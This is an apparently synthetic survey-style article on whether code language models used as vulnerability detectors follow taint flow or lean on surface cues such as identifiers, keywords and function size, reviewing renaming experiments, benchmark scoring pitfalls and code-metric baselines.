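# Surface Patterns and Taint Flow in Code Language Models: Do Vulnerability Detectors Follow the Data?

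## What a detector must work out, and what it can get away with

A code language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of source code. Programmers use these models mostly to write software, but also to check it for security flaws. A vulnerability detector is any model or tool that labels a piece of code vulnerable or safe. Much of the research on detectors concerns injection flaws, in which data from an outsider reaches a sensitive operation without a check. Whether a program has such a flaw depends on where the data goes. But vulnerable programs also tend to differ from safe ones in the functions they call, the names they use and often their length, so a model that has learned these differences can score well on a test without following the data.

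### Four lines of code, and a fifth

The best-known injection flaw is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the flaw is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to MITRE's *CWE-89* entry, a program has the flaw when it builds an SQL command from outside input and fails to neutralise the characters that mean something in SQL. A minimal case in Python:

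```
name  = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
rows  = db.execute(query)
return rows
```

The first line takes a name from a web request, so anyone on the internet can choose its value. A visitor who types `Ann` gets Ann's record. A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quoted string early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user.

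The first line is the *source*, the point where untrusted data enters. The call to `db.execute` is the *sink*, an operation that is dangerous if untrusted data reaches it. The *taint flow* is the path between them, from the request into `name`, then into `query`, then into the database. A *sanitizer* is code that makes untrusted data safe for a particular sink, for instance by escaping quotation marks. It has to suit the sink because text that is harmless in an SQL query can still do damage in a shell command. Rejecting suspicious characters outright works badly because it can block legitimate input, such as MITRE's example of the surname O'Reilly, which contains an apostrophe. A parameterized query is a better repair because it passes the command and the value to the database separately, so the value is never interpreted as SQL.

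Now add one line:

```
name  = request.args["name"]
name  = "guest"
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
rows  = db.execute(query)
return rows
```

The program discards the visitor's text before using it, so the query is the same every time and the program is safe. It still has the source, the pasted-together query and the database call, and almost every word is the same as in the vulnerable version. Moving the new line to the top makes the program vulnerable again, because the request then overwrites the constant. These two five-line programs contain exactly the same words, so a detector that registers only which words occur must give both the same answer and be wrong about one of them.

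### The propagation rule

Taint analysis is the standard way to work out the answer mechanically. It keeps a set T of tainted variables and goes through the program one statement at a time. A variable becomes tainted if the program computes it from anything tainted, a sanitizer clears the taint, and the analysis raises an alarm when a tainted value reaches a sink. Su, Navas and Gurfinkel (2026), in *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation*, give the rule for a statement that reads the locations S and writes the locations D:

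T′ = (T \ D) ∪ { l ∈ D : S ∩ T ≠ ∅ }

The statement first removes from T whatever it overwrites. It then puts those locations back if at least one of the things it read was tainted. A constant reads nothing, S is empty, and the variable stays clean. Run on the two versions of the example, the rule gives:

| Statement | T, original program | T, with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| `name = request.args["name"]` | {name} | {name} |
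| `name = "guest"` | (not in the program) | { } |
| `query = "SELECT …" + name + "'"` | {name, query} | { } |
| `db.execute(query)` | alarm | no alarm |

In real software, taint passes through more steps, and the steps are less obvious. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language for describing how individual operations treat taint, with the actions `source`, `propagate`, `clear` and `sink`. Its example is a flaw in React Router, a widely used JavaScript library. The server takes a cookie, which the visitor controls, decodes it, parses it, passes the result through an array operation and a function that joins file paths, and opens the file at the resulting path. An attacker can therefore read files that were never meant to be public. In the application's code, all of this is a single call, `getSession(cookieHeader)`, which hides seven built-in operations. The analysis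 needs a rule for whether each operation passes taint from its input to its output, and if even one rule is missing, it can lose the flow.

### Why no tool gets it exactly right

No detector can be correct on every program. Suppose one were, and we inserted an arbitrary harmless computation after the first line of the four-line program. The program would reach the database call, and so be vulnerable, only if that computation finished. The detector could therefore be used to determine whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

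Real tools therefore approximate, and they make two kinds of error. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, call these overtainting, where an analysis marks a value as tainted although it does not derive from a source, and undertainting, where it misses a real flow. The propagation rule makes both errors. If a program computes `b = a XOR a`, the result is always zero, yet the rule taints `b` whenever `a` is tainted. If a program sets `y = 1` only when the user's input equals 1, `y` reveals something about the input, but the rule leaves it clean because the statement only copies a constant. Su and colleagues track only explicit flows and leave flows through such conditions to later work.

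Memory is another source of error. A static analyser cannot track every memory location separately, so it uses one abstract cell to represent several. In Su and colleagues' analysis, an assignment can clear the taint of a variable but never that of a cell, because the other locations the cell represents may still hold untrusted data. The cell stays tainted even if the program reads a value from memory, sanitizes it and writes it back.

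Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example of a false alarm caused by this sort of coarseness. A Java test program stores the user's input in a hash map, a table of keys and values, under the key `keyB`, and stores a harmless constant under `keyA`. It then uses the value of `keyA` in a system command. Nothing the user types can reach the command, but two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, raise an alarm because they register that tainted data went into the map and that something came out of it. *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis* (2023) attributes a considerable number of earlier tools' false alarms to their ignoring complex sanitizers, such as a check that rules out an overflow a few lines later.

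An analysis also depends on its lists of sources and sinks. If a source is missing, the tool overlooks every flow that starts there; if a source is listed wrongly, the tool reports harmless flows. Chow, Schäfer and Pradel (2023) argue in *Beware of the Unexpected* that the right list sometimes depends on names. In the JavaScript library execa, the function `execaCommand` has a parameter `command` that ends up in an operating-system command, as the function intends. In the date library moment, a parameter meant to hold the name of a locale could let an attacker execute code. Only the second flow is a flaw, and a programmer can tell this largely from the names. A detector can therefore reasonably use names, as long as it doesn't rely on a name that conflicts with the actual flow.

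### Three pictures of a program

Analysers and some code language models work on structures derived from a program's text rather than the raw text. The *abstract syntax tree* (AST) is the nested structure of statements and expressions that a parser produces from the program. The *control-flow graph* connects each statement to the statements that can run directly after it, so an `if` has two outgoing edges and a loop has an edge leading back. The *data-flow graph* connects each place where the program sets a value to the places that may use that value.

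Adding the line `name = "guest"` changes each representation differently. The syntax tree gains a small branch, and the control-flow graph gains one more node in a straight sequence. The data-flow graph loses the edge from the web request to the query, and without that edge the code is no longer vulnerable. A model that receives only text or a syntax tree must work out for itself whether that edge exists, though its input contains all the information it needs.

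### Three ways to use a model

The older design puts a classifier on top of an encoder. The encoder is a network that turns code into a list of numbers, and the classifier, a small layer trained on labelled examples, turns those numbers into a probability that the code is vulnerable. LineVul, a detector for C and C++ built on the encoder CodeBERT, uses this design. Its input is typically a single function. If the taint source is in another function, the input lacks the evidence needed to determine whether the code is vulnerable, and the detector can at best guess from how the code looks.

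A prompted model is a general language model that receives code with an instruction and writes its verdict as text. Researchers may let it reason first or forbid that, and they may also fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples. An agent is a language model that can use tools over many steps. It opens other files, searches the repository and perhaps runs something before deciding. The agents in Xiong and Zhang's study received an analyser's warning and access to the code, and had to determine whether the warning was real.

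These designs differ in how much an observer can learn from a wrong answer. If an agent never opened the file containing the sanitizer, the observer can see that in the record of its actions. An encoder returns only a number, so researchers have to find out what affects it by changing the input and comparing the results, or by examining the inside of the network.

### Shortcuts

A *surface cue* is a feature of the text or shape of code that one can identify without working out what the code does, such as a variable name, a call to a certain function, or the number of lines. A cue becomes a *shortcut* when it predicts the training labels without determining them and the model learns to rely on it.

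Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, make this precise for prediction in general. They divide the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. Write y for the label. During training the spurious feature carries information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, and during deployment it carries none:

- training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
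- deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious feature.

For code, the natural core feature is whether untrusted data reaches a sink unsanitized. If this feature completely determined the label, no other feature could add information about the label, in training or afterwards, so shortcuts could not occur under a strict reading of the definition. The definition still applies if labels are noisy, as they often are in datasets that infer them from security patches. It also applies if the core feature is taken to be the model's own imperfect estimate of the flow. In that case, a suggestive function name does add information, until the model is run on code where the name no longer predicts the flow. This second reading seems closer to what researchers usually have in mind.

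The study is about optimisation algorithms, not code, but its test carries over well to code. The researchers trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms only compare which values are larger, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order does not affect them. But the stretching cut the model's R², a measure of prediction quality for which 1 is perfect, from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect, scored 0.45 both times. The first model's higher score on the original problems gave no sign that part of its advantage came from information the algorithms ignore.

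### What would count as understanding

The equivalent for code is a *meaning-preserving rewrite*, an edit that changes a program's text but not its behaviour, such as renaming `name` to `v1`. The correct verdict stays the same, so the detector's verdict should too. A *flow-changing edit* leaves most of the text alone but opens or closes a taint flow, as the line `name = "guest"` does, so the verdict should change.

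Together these give a workable definition of semantic understanding that does not depend on what goes on inside a model. Take a program p that the detector f judges correctly. The detector understands p, in this sense, if

- f(r(p)) = f(p) for every meaning-preserving rewrite r, and
- f(e(p)) ≠ f(p) for every flow-changing edit e.

A detector's verdict should stay the same under renaming and change when an edit closes the flow, but neither result means much alone. A detector that calls everything vulnerable is perfectly stable under renaming, and one that changes its verdict at every edit will catch every closed flow. No experiment can try all rewrites and edits, so researchers can only measure understanding relative to the ones they thought of. For example, a model might pass the test with `name = "guest"` because it has learned that setting a variable to a constant near a database call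 usually means the code is safe. Moving the line to the top of the program would expose this new shortcut.

### Scores, and how to earn them by flagging everything

Most published studies instead measure how often a detector is right on a fixed collection of samples, using four counts: vulnerable samples that the detector flags (true positives, TP) or misses (false negatives, FN), and safe samples that it flags (false positives, FP) or does not flag (true negatives, TN).

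- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable samples flagged.
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe samples wrongly flagged.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that is low if either of the two is low.

F1 is a popular headline number, but it has a weakness that is easy to see in a standard test collection, the OWASP Benchmark, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Version 1.2, released in 2016, has 2,740 small Java web programs, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are safe. Many of the safe ones look vulnerable. OWASP explains that in many cases unsafe data comes in from the browser, but the program replaces it with static content before the sink, which is the `name = "guest"` trick in Java. Some vendors of analysis tools think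 it is fair to report such code as weak anyway, but the Benchmark counts the report as a false alarm because nobody can exploit the program.

A score on the OWASP Benchmark is limited evidence because most of the programs are, by OWASP's own account, considerably simpler than real applications, and because not all of them test data flow. By Xiong and Zhang's breakdown, 1,042 of the 2,740 programs concern weak cryptography, weak hashing, weak random numbers or insecure cookies. Those cases depend mainly on which routine or setting the program uses, so a keyword can be the right thing to look at. An overall score combines them with the cases that test data flow.

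A detector that calls every sample vulnerable finds all 1,415 flaws, so its recall is 1. It also flags all 1,325 safe programs, so its FPR is 1. Its precision is 1,415 / 2,740 = 0.516, and its F1 is 2 × 0.516 × 1 / (0.516 + 1) = 0.681. That F1 looks decent, even though the detector has not read any code. OWASP notes that such a tool "adds no value" and instead scores tools by recall minus FPR, which is 0 for flagging everything or nothing and about 0 for tossing a coin.

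Flagging every program scores 0.681, which is not easy to beat. The table compares that score with those of four analysers, which Xiong and Zhang ran with default rules, and of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same 2,740 programs, first without fine-tuning and then after fine-tuning on C and C++ code, with about 3,100 examples in one run and about 70,700 in another.

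| Detector | Recall | FPR | F1 | Recall − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.000 |
| CodeQL | 0.970 | 0.682 | 0.744 | 0.288 |
| Semgrep | 0.904 | 0.748 | 0.694 | 0.156 |
| SonarQube | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.673 | 0.010 |
| Joern | 0.082 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.653 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, 3,100 examples | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.082 |
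| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, 70,700 examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.000 |

SonarQube and Joern are equally poor at telling vulnerable programs from safe ones, with a difference of 0.010 each. Their F1 scores, 0.673 and 0.143, differ only because SonarQube flags almost every program and Joern flags almost none. Flagging every program would give a higher F1 than SonarQube's.

The rows for Qwen3-8B are more worrying, since fine-tuning is supposed to help. The share of safe programs that the model flags climbs from 76% to 87% to 100%, while F1 goes from 0.653 to 0.688 to 0.681, which on its own looks like a small gain that levels off. After two passes through the larger training set, the model's scores match those of the flag-everything detector to four decimal places. Chen and colleagues got the same figures from another small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, after fine-tuning it on syntax trees.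 Both models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026 and had to answer without reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about what a strong model can do.

The baseline also depends on the fraction of samples that are vulnerable. If that fraction is p, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.67 when half the samples are vulnerable, 0.18 when a tenth are, and 0.02 when one in a hundred is. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be worse than the baseline on the OWASP Benchmark but impressive on a collection that resembles ordinary code, where flaws are rare.

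## Dependence on names and keywords

A detector can react to three kinds of words in a program. *Identifiers* are names the programmer chose, such as `name` and `query` in the SQL example. *API names*, such as `execute`, refer to functions that a library or the language provides. *String literals* are quoted text in the code, such as the name of an encryption algorithm.

Identifiers should matter least, since renaming `query` to `x`, or even to `safe_query`, is a meaning-preserving rewrite. Taint analysis is indifferent to it. If ρ is a renaming that keeps different variables different, and T(p) is the set of tainted variables at some point in program p, then

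T(ρ(p)) = ρ(T(p))

Renaming variables changes the names in the tainted set, but taint analysis still raises the alarm in the same place. Changing API names or strings, however, usually changes what the program does. In Java, `Cipher.getInstance("DES/CBC/PKCS5Padding")` selects a weak cipher and `Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding")` a strong one, so a detector of weak encryption has to read the string. A detector that reacts to `execute` is at fault only if it treats the call as a flaw regardless of what data reaches it.

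Names can be far more informative in training data than in ordinary code. Juliet is a large collection of synthetic C and C++ test programs from the American standards agency NIST, and its function names contain the flaw's catalogue number and the word "bad" or "good". Chen and colleagues replaced those names with neutral ones and deleted all comments before training on Juliet, because the model could otherwise have learned to read the label from a function's first line.

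### Changing the names and nothing else

The most direct test for dependence on identifiers is to change them and leave everything else alone. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) do this with a framework they call Face/Off, which produces three renamed versions of a function:

- *Similar* names are close in meaning to the originals, as judged by the encoder CodeBERT.
- *Anonymous* names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
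- *Misleading* names come from an unrelated "donor" function. The framework matches them up by kind and order of appearance.

To keep behaviour the same, the researchers rename only names that the function itself defines, and skip cases where a program might look up a name while running. They then check that the syntax trees before and after renaming are identical apart from the renamed identifiers.

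The models had to judge whether a description fits a function, find the function that fits a query, summarise a function in one sentence, and complete a half-written function. None of these four main tasks involves detecting vulnerabilities. On the first task, GPT-4o-mini was right 88.3% of the time with the original names, 84.7% with similar ones, 79.7% with anonymous ones and 67.9% with misleading ones. Most of the drop in accuracy came from rejecting correct descriptions, of which it accepted 77% with the original names and 39% with the misleading ones.

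Misleading names lowered CodeBERT's code-search score from 93.1 to 37.1, where the score is the average of 1/rank of the right function, times 100. Adding data-flow information to CodeBERT's training, as GraphCodeBERT does, helped only a little. GraphCodeBERT's score fell from 94.0 to 45.8.

A lower score might only mean that the model has lost a useful hint. To test whether models follow misleading names, Shen and colleagues gave each model a function and two descriptions, the correct one and the donor's, and asked it to choose.

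| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

In the last row, GPT-4o-mini does no worse when the names are blank, so the code alone is enough for this choice. With misleading names, it gets the same code but picks the donor's description about a quarter of the time. The completion task produced a similar case. GPT-3.5-turbo received the beginning of a function that computes mean absolute deviation, with names from a function that counts odd and even digits, and wrote code that counted odd and even numbers.

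The summarisation results are weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues score a summary by its word overlap with a human-written description, and a good description often repeats words from the identifiers. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 on intact code and still scored 15.0 when the researchers randomly shuffled every token in the function. Because the score drops so little when the code is scrambled, it cannot show much about whether the model followed the code.

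A control experiment limits the finding. The researchers picked 317 Python variables whose type is evident from nearby code, such as an assignment of a list, and renamed them one at a time. Accuracy at naming the type changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Names seem to have little influence when the answer is one step away in the code. But this test was easy, with many results near the ceiling and all the other names intact. Deciding whether a taint flow exists usually takes more steps than deciding whether a variable is a list.

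Attempts to remove the dependence had partial success. Shen and colleagues showed the larger models examples of renamed code, told them that names might be altered, and instructed them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. Several scores on misleading names improved, but none reached the level of the original names. They also fine-tuned smaller models on anonymised code. This raised CodeT5's summary score under misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered it under the original names from 22.6 to 20.9, shrinking the gap by almost half.

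### Renaming tests on newer models

Although the study is from 2026, every model in it dates from 2024 or earlier. Later models give a much more mixed picture.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) had models predict what short Python functions return, before and after replacing the variable names with common but irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy went from 99.2% to 98.4%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, but probably not because the model depends severely on names. Its accuracy fell nearly as far with the original names, to 79.6% when the researchers changed only the inputs and to 76.2% when they only added instructions to the prompt. The odd figure is therefore the original 99.2%, perhaps because the model had seen this public benchmark in training, though the experiments do not establish that.

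Agents seem able to ignore names in small programs. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 16 security challenges in Python. Each challenge hides a secret that the agent must recover. The agents solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% after the researchers had renamed every variable, function and class, with 1,040 attempts at each version. Many of the challenges are easy, and some only require the agent to run or slightly modify a script. Renaming had a larger effect when the researchers had also inserted useless loops, conditions, functions and comments, lowering the success rate from 64.0% to 55.7%. Nearly all failures in the study happened because the agent ran out of tokens, not because it gave a wrong answer, so good names apparently save an agent work.

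In large codebases, that saving may determine whether an agent succeeds. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a C or C++ project and asked for an input that crashes the project but not its patched version. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and in 23.3% after the identifiers were replaced with confusing ones. Removing the comments lowered its success rate by only 5 percentage points, and inserting dead code lowered it by 10.

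Zhu and colleagues also told the agent which edit they had made and let it rewrite the code before the analysis, with a separate budget. It then undid the renaming easily. The agent could therefore probably work out what the variables stood for, but without prompting it probably did not make the effort and searched in the wrong places. This would also explain the difference from the Python challenges, since an agent can read a short script from top to bottom but has to choose what to read in a large project.

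The agent framework matters as well as the model. In *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), a study of program repair under rewrites that include renaming, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one framework and the most brittle in another.

### False alarms after fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues measured missed flaws. The most detailed evidence on false alarms comes from Chen and colleagues' study of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They argue that Qwen came to flag every OWASP program because, during fine-tuning on C and C++ text, it had memorised function names, strings and idioms as signs of a flaw. Safe Java programs contain many similar ones, so the model flags them too.

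To test this, the researchers took the model trained on about 3,100 text examples and, without further training, gave it the Java programs as syntax trees written out as text. If the alarms depended on how source code looks, many should disappear. Of the 1,147 false alarms, 427 disappeared and 53 new ones appeared, leaving 773 and lowering the false positive rate from 0.866 to 0.583. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,108 Python programs and also trained a model on trees from the start.

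| Qwen3-8B trained on | Input | Java: recall | Java: FPR | Java: recall − FPR | Python: recall | Python: FPR | Python: recall − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | text | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.067 | 0.893 | 0.703 | 0.190 |
| nothing further | trees | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| text | text | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.082 | 0.976 | 0.858 | 0.118 |
| text | trees | 0.723 | 0.583 | 0.140 | 0.698 | 0.554 | 0.144 |
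| trees | trees | 0.987 | 0.995 | −0.008 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.000 |
| trees | text | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0.046 | 0.857 | 0.874 | −0.017 |

Qwen without fine-tuning flags practically every tree, so trees do not generally make a model flag less code. The drop occurs only after training on text, as Chen and colleagues' account predicts. Llama shows the same pattern on Java, but much more weakly, with its false positive rate falling from 0.983 to 0.905.

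However, recall also fell, from 0.948 to 0.723. The switch to trees removed a net 374 false alarms and about 319 correct ones. Withdrawing a third of the text model's alarms at random would have given the same false positive rate of 0.583, with a recall of about 0.64. The actual recall is higher, so the withdrawn alarms were somewhat more often false than true. But much of the drop in false positives comes from the tree model flagging less code overall.

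Even the rise in recall minus FPR, from 0.08 to 0.14, does not clearly show that the detector got better at telling vulnerable programs from safe ones. The difference is zero for a detector that flags every program or none, so making an oversensitive detector flag fewer programs can raise it without changing how well the detector ranks programs by risk. Comparing predicted probabilities as well as verdicts would distinguish the two explanations. In Python, the model without fine-tuning did better on text (0.19) than the text-trained model did on trees (0.14).

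Treating this as a test of words is also a problem because identifiers such as `Random` and `SecureRandom` still appear in the tree, only in a longer and more deeply nested setting. Chen and colleagues argue that this setting breaks up the patterns the model had learned, and they may be right. If so, the model depends on the format in which code is written rather than on particular words, and measuring how much the words contribute would require a renaming test.

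The researchers find support in the differences between flaw types. For weak randomness (CWE-330), which means calling the wrong random-number generator, the false positive rate fell from 0.771 to 0.244. For command injection (CWE-78), it fell only from 0.992 to 0.888. They read this as a gradient from flaws with a distinctive vocabulary to flaws with a distinctive structure. The rest of the ranking doesn't fit this gradient well. Path traversal, in which untrusted data ends up in a file path, depends on data flow, yet it improved by 0.41, compared with only 0.26 for weak hashing, which depends on the name of an algorithm. Chen and colleagues also found that neither the overlap in vocabulary between languages nor the share of tokens that survive in the tree predicts which flaw types improve (R² of 0.013 and 0.041). Without recall for each flaw type on tree input, the improvement on weak randomness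 could mean that the model had mostly stopped flagging that category.

Weak encryption (CWE-327) went the other way, rising from 0.603 to 0.707, and the results within this category are perhaps the study's best evidence for keyword dependence. Some of the safe programs use the cipher AES in GCM mode and others use it in CCM mode, both of which are safe. On text input, the text-trained model flagged 4 of the 40 GCM programs and 25 of the 26 CCM programs. Fine-tuning did not create this difference, since the original Qwen3-8B already flagged 20% of the GCM programs and 85% of the CCM programs. A likely reason is that GCM is far more common in published code, so the model has learned to associate the string "GCM" with good practice, but not "CCM". The low false positive rate on GCM programs would then come from a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. The shortcut partly fails on tree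 input, where the model flags 19 of the 40 GCM programs.

Training on syntax trees instead of source text, which might be expected to reduce memorisation of surface patterns, made things worse. The model trained on about 3,100 trees flagged 99.5% of the safe Java programs as vulnerable when it received them as trees, and one trained on the full set flagged 97.0%. Llama flagged all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a tree written as a flat string has its own recurring patterns, which the model memorises just as easily. The result would look the same if the model had learned nothing transferable and labelled any unfamiliar code vulnerable.

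### When a name is good evidence

One can object that this dependence is not a defect. Programmers choose names to tell readers what code does, and experienced reviewers rely on them. Chow and colleagues' example of the two JavaScript libraries shows that a parameter's name can settle whether a flow is a vulnerability. Shen and colleagues accept the objection and say that models should not ignore identifiers.

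Whether a name is legitimate evidence depends on what else the detector can see. If the code in front of it settles whether tainted data reaches the sink, then

P(vulnerable | code, names) = P(vulnerable | code)

and a name should make no difference. If the code calls `escape_sql(name)` and the body of that function is in another file, the code does not settle the matter and the name is the best evidence available. A reader with limited time or skill is in between, because even visible code leaves some doubt about what it does. The right weight for a name therefore falls as the reader gets better at following the code.

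Names can also carry information that is useful in one project but not in another. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026), renaming the identifiers in the test code made a small classifier worse when its training and test functions came from a random split of the same data, but slightly better when it was trained on one project, FFmpeg, and tested on another, QEMU.

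Misleading names can affect people too. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared language models with an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. Misleading names lowered the beginners' accuracy from 34% to 26%. The most experienced students improved from 40% to 56%, though the 56% seems to rest on fewer than thirty answers. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was unaffected by meaningless names (64% before and after) but, like the beginners, did worse with misleading ones, dropping to 52%. The comparison covers only small models, mostly from 2025 or earlier.

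The objection does not cover cases where a name contradicts the visible code. A good reviewer who sees that `safe_query` contains raw user input believes the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on such conflicts by giving wrong names to variables in a JavaScript program that simulates physical forces, such as `attraction` for a repulsive force. When the code was readable, the model noticed the wrong names, for instance by tracing the signs in the formulas, although he ran each of these tests only once.

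He then obfuscated the program, scrambling its control flow and encoding its strings, and asked the model to restore it. This time the model kept the wrong names in all eight baseline runs, and in all five runs with a second program, a path-finding algorithm. But in 15 of 17 runs on the physics program, by his own unblinded scoring, the model's comments described the operation correctly. For example, a variable called `attraction` had a comment about the strength of repulsion. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics did not help in any run. When he asked it to write a fresh implementation instead, the wrong names appeared in one of five runs on the physics program and in none of five on the path-finding program.

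These runs show that the model can read code correctly and still use a wrong name in the same answer. The task's wording affected which names the model used more than a direct instruction to verify them did. The runs do not show that the model misread the code, because keeping wrong names is defensible if the task is to recover the original source.

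## Dependence on syntactic structure and size

Renaming every variable in a function leaves its shape unchanged. It still has the same number of lines, the same loops and the same depth of nesting. These features reveal little about where data goes, but they correlate with whether a function has a flaw, partly for a trivial reason. If each line has a small, independent chance q of containing a flaw, then a function of n lines contains at least one with probability

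P(vulnerable | n) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq, when nq is small.

If every line has the same small chance of containing a vulnerability, a function ten times as long is almost ten times as likely to be vulnerable. A detector can exploit this by measuring only length. This helps a reviewer little, because the longer function also takes about ten times as long to check.

### Code metrics as a detector

Since the 1970s, software engineers have described the shape of code with *code metrics*, such as the number of loops in a function. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested how much code language models add to them. They defined 23 metrics, each of which turns a syntax tree t into a number in three steps:

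μ(t) = R(M(F(t)))

The filter F selects all subtrees of a certain kind, the map M assigns a number to each, and the reduction R combines these numbers, usually into a sum or a maximum. Five of the metrics count questionable coding practices such as the use of `goto`, twelve measure complexity, three count memory operations, and three describe the whole tree, for instance by its number of nodes.

Take a short C function that copies a string into a block of memory with room for `size` characters:

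```
int copy_name(char *dst, int size, const char *src) {
    int n = strlen(src);
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
    return n;
}
```

The function never compares `n` with `size`, so a long input overwrites whatever lies behind `dst` in memory. To count local variables, F selects the declarations `int n = strlen(src);` and `int i = 0;`, M assigns 1 to each, and R adds them up to 2. A programmer could repair the function by inserting `if (n >= size) return -1;` before the loop, which changes some of the metrics:

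| Metric | F selects | M assigns | R | Vulnerable | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local variables | declarations | 1 | sum | 2 | 2 |
| Loops | loop statements | 1 | sum | 1 | 1 |
| Longest expression | two-sided expressions | number of operands | maximum | 2 | 2 |
| Return statements | `return` statements | 1 | sum | 1 | 2 |
| One-sided conditions | `if` without `else` | 1 | sum | 0 | 1 |

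The repair makes the function larger and more complex, so a detector that uses size as a sign of danger would rate it riskier than before. If the programmer wrote `n < size` by mistake, the flaw would return, but all 23 metrics would stay the same.

Weissberg and colleagues computed the metrics for the functions in PrimeVul, a benchmark of about 224,500 C and C++ functions with labels from security fixes. They then ran an automated tool for ten minutes to choose and combine conventional classifiers. They compared the resulting classifier with five fine-tuned code language models, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. The table omits GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored about the same as GPT-4o. The precision–recall area summarises precision across all alarm thresholds, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − FPR.

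| Detector | Parameters | F1 | Precision–recall area | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 metrics | 7 million | 20.32 | 13.80 | 62.2 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69 | 13.32 | 67.2 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50 | 13.38 | 69.2 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.57 | 13.22 | 63.2 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48 | 11.68 | 68.4 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.09 | 12.46 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | not public | 5.31 | 2.50 | 54.2 |
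| Random guessing | – | 4.42 | 2.33 | 50.2 |

The 23 metrics together come within 0.4 points of the best F1, well inside the margin of error. The number of local variables alone reaches over 90% of the F1 of all 23 metrics, and eight metrics each reach over 75%. Leaving out any single metric makes little difference because the others carry much the same information.

More detailed representations of program structure did no better. Two neural networks that work on graphs of control and data flow had F1 scores of at most 17.8, and Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained on syntax trees flagged nearly every safe program as vulnerable.

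GPT-4o's score is barely above 4.6, the score for flagging everything in this data. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was never trained on PrimeVul's labels, so it could not learn how strongly they depend on size. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that counting local variables is a better way to judge code than using GPT-4o.

Whether the metrics match the fine-tuned models also depends on the measure. Their balanced accuracy is lower than that of all five models, and ten points below StarCoder 2's. The average scores imply that StarCoder 2 detected somewhat more than half of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 12% of the safe ones, while the metrics detected a little over a quarter and flagged 3 to 4%. A different alarm threshold could account for much of the gap in balanced accuracy. On the area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, the metrics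 do at least as well as the fine-tuned models.

### Do equal scores mean equal methods?

Detectors that work differently can get the same score, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for evidence that the models use the same information as the metrics.

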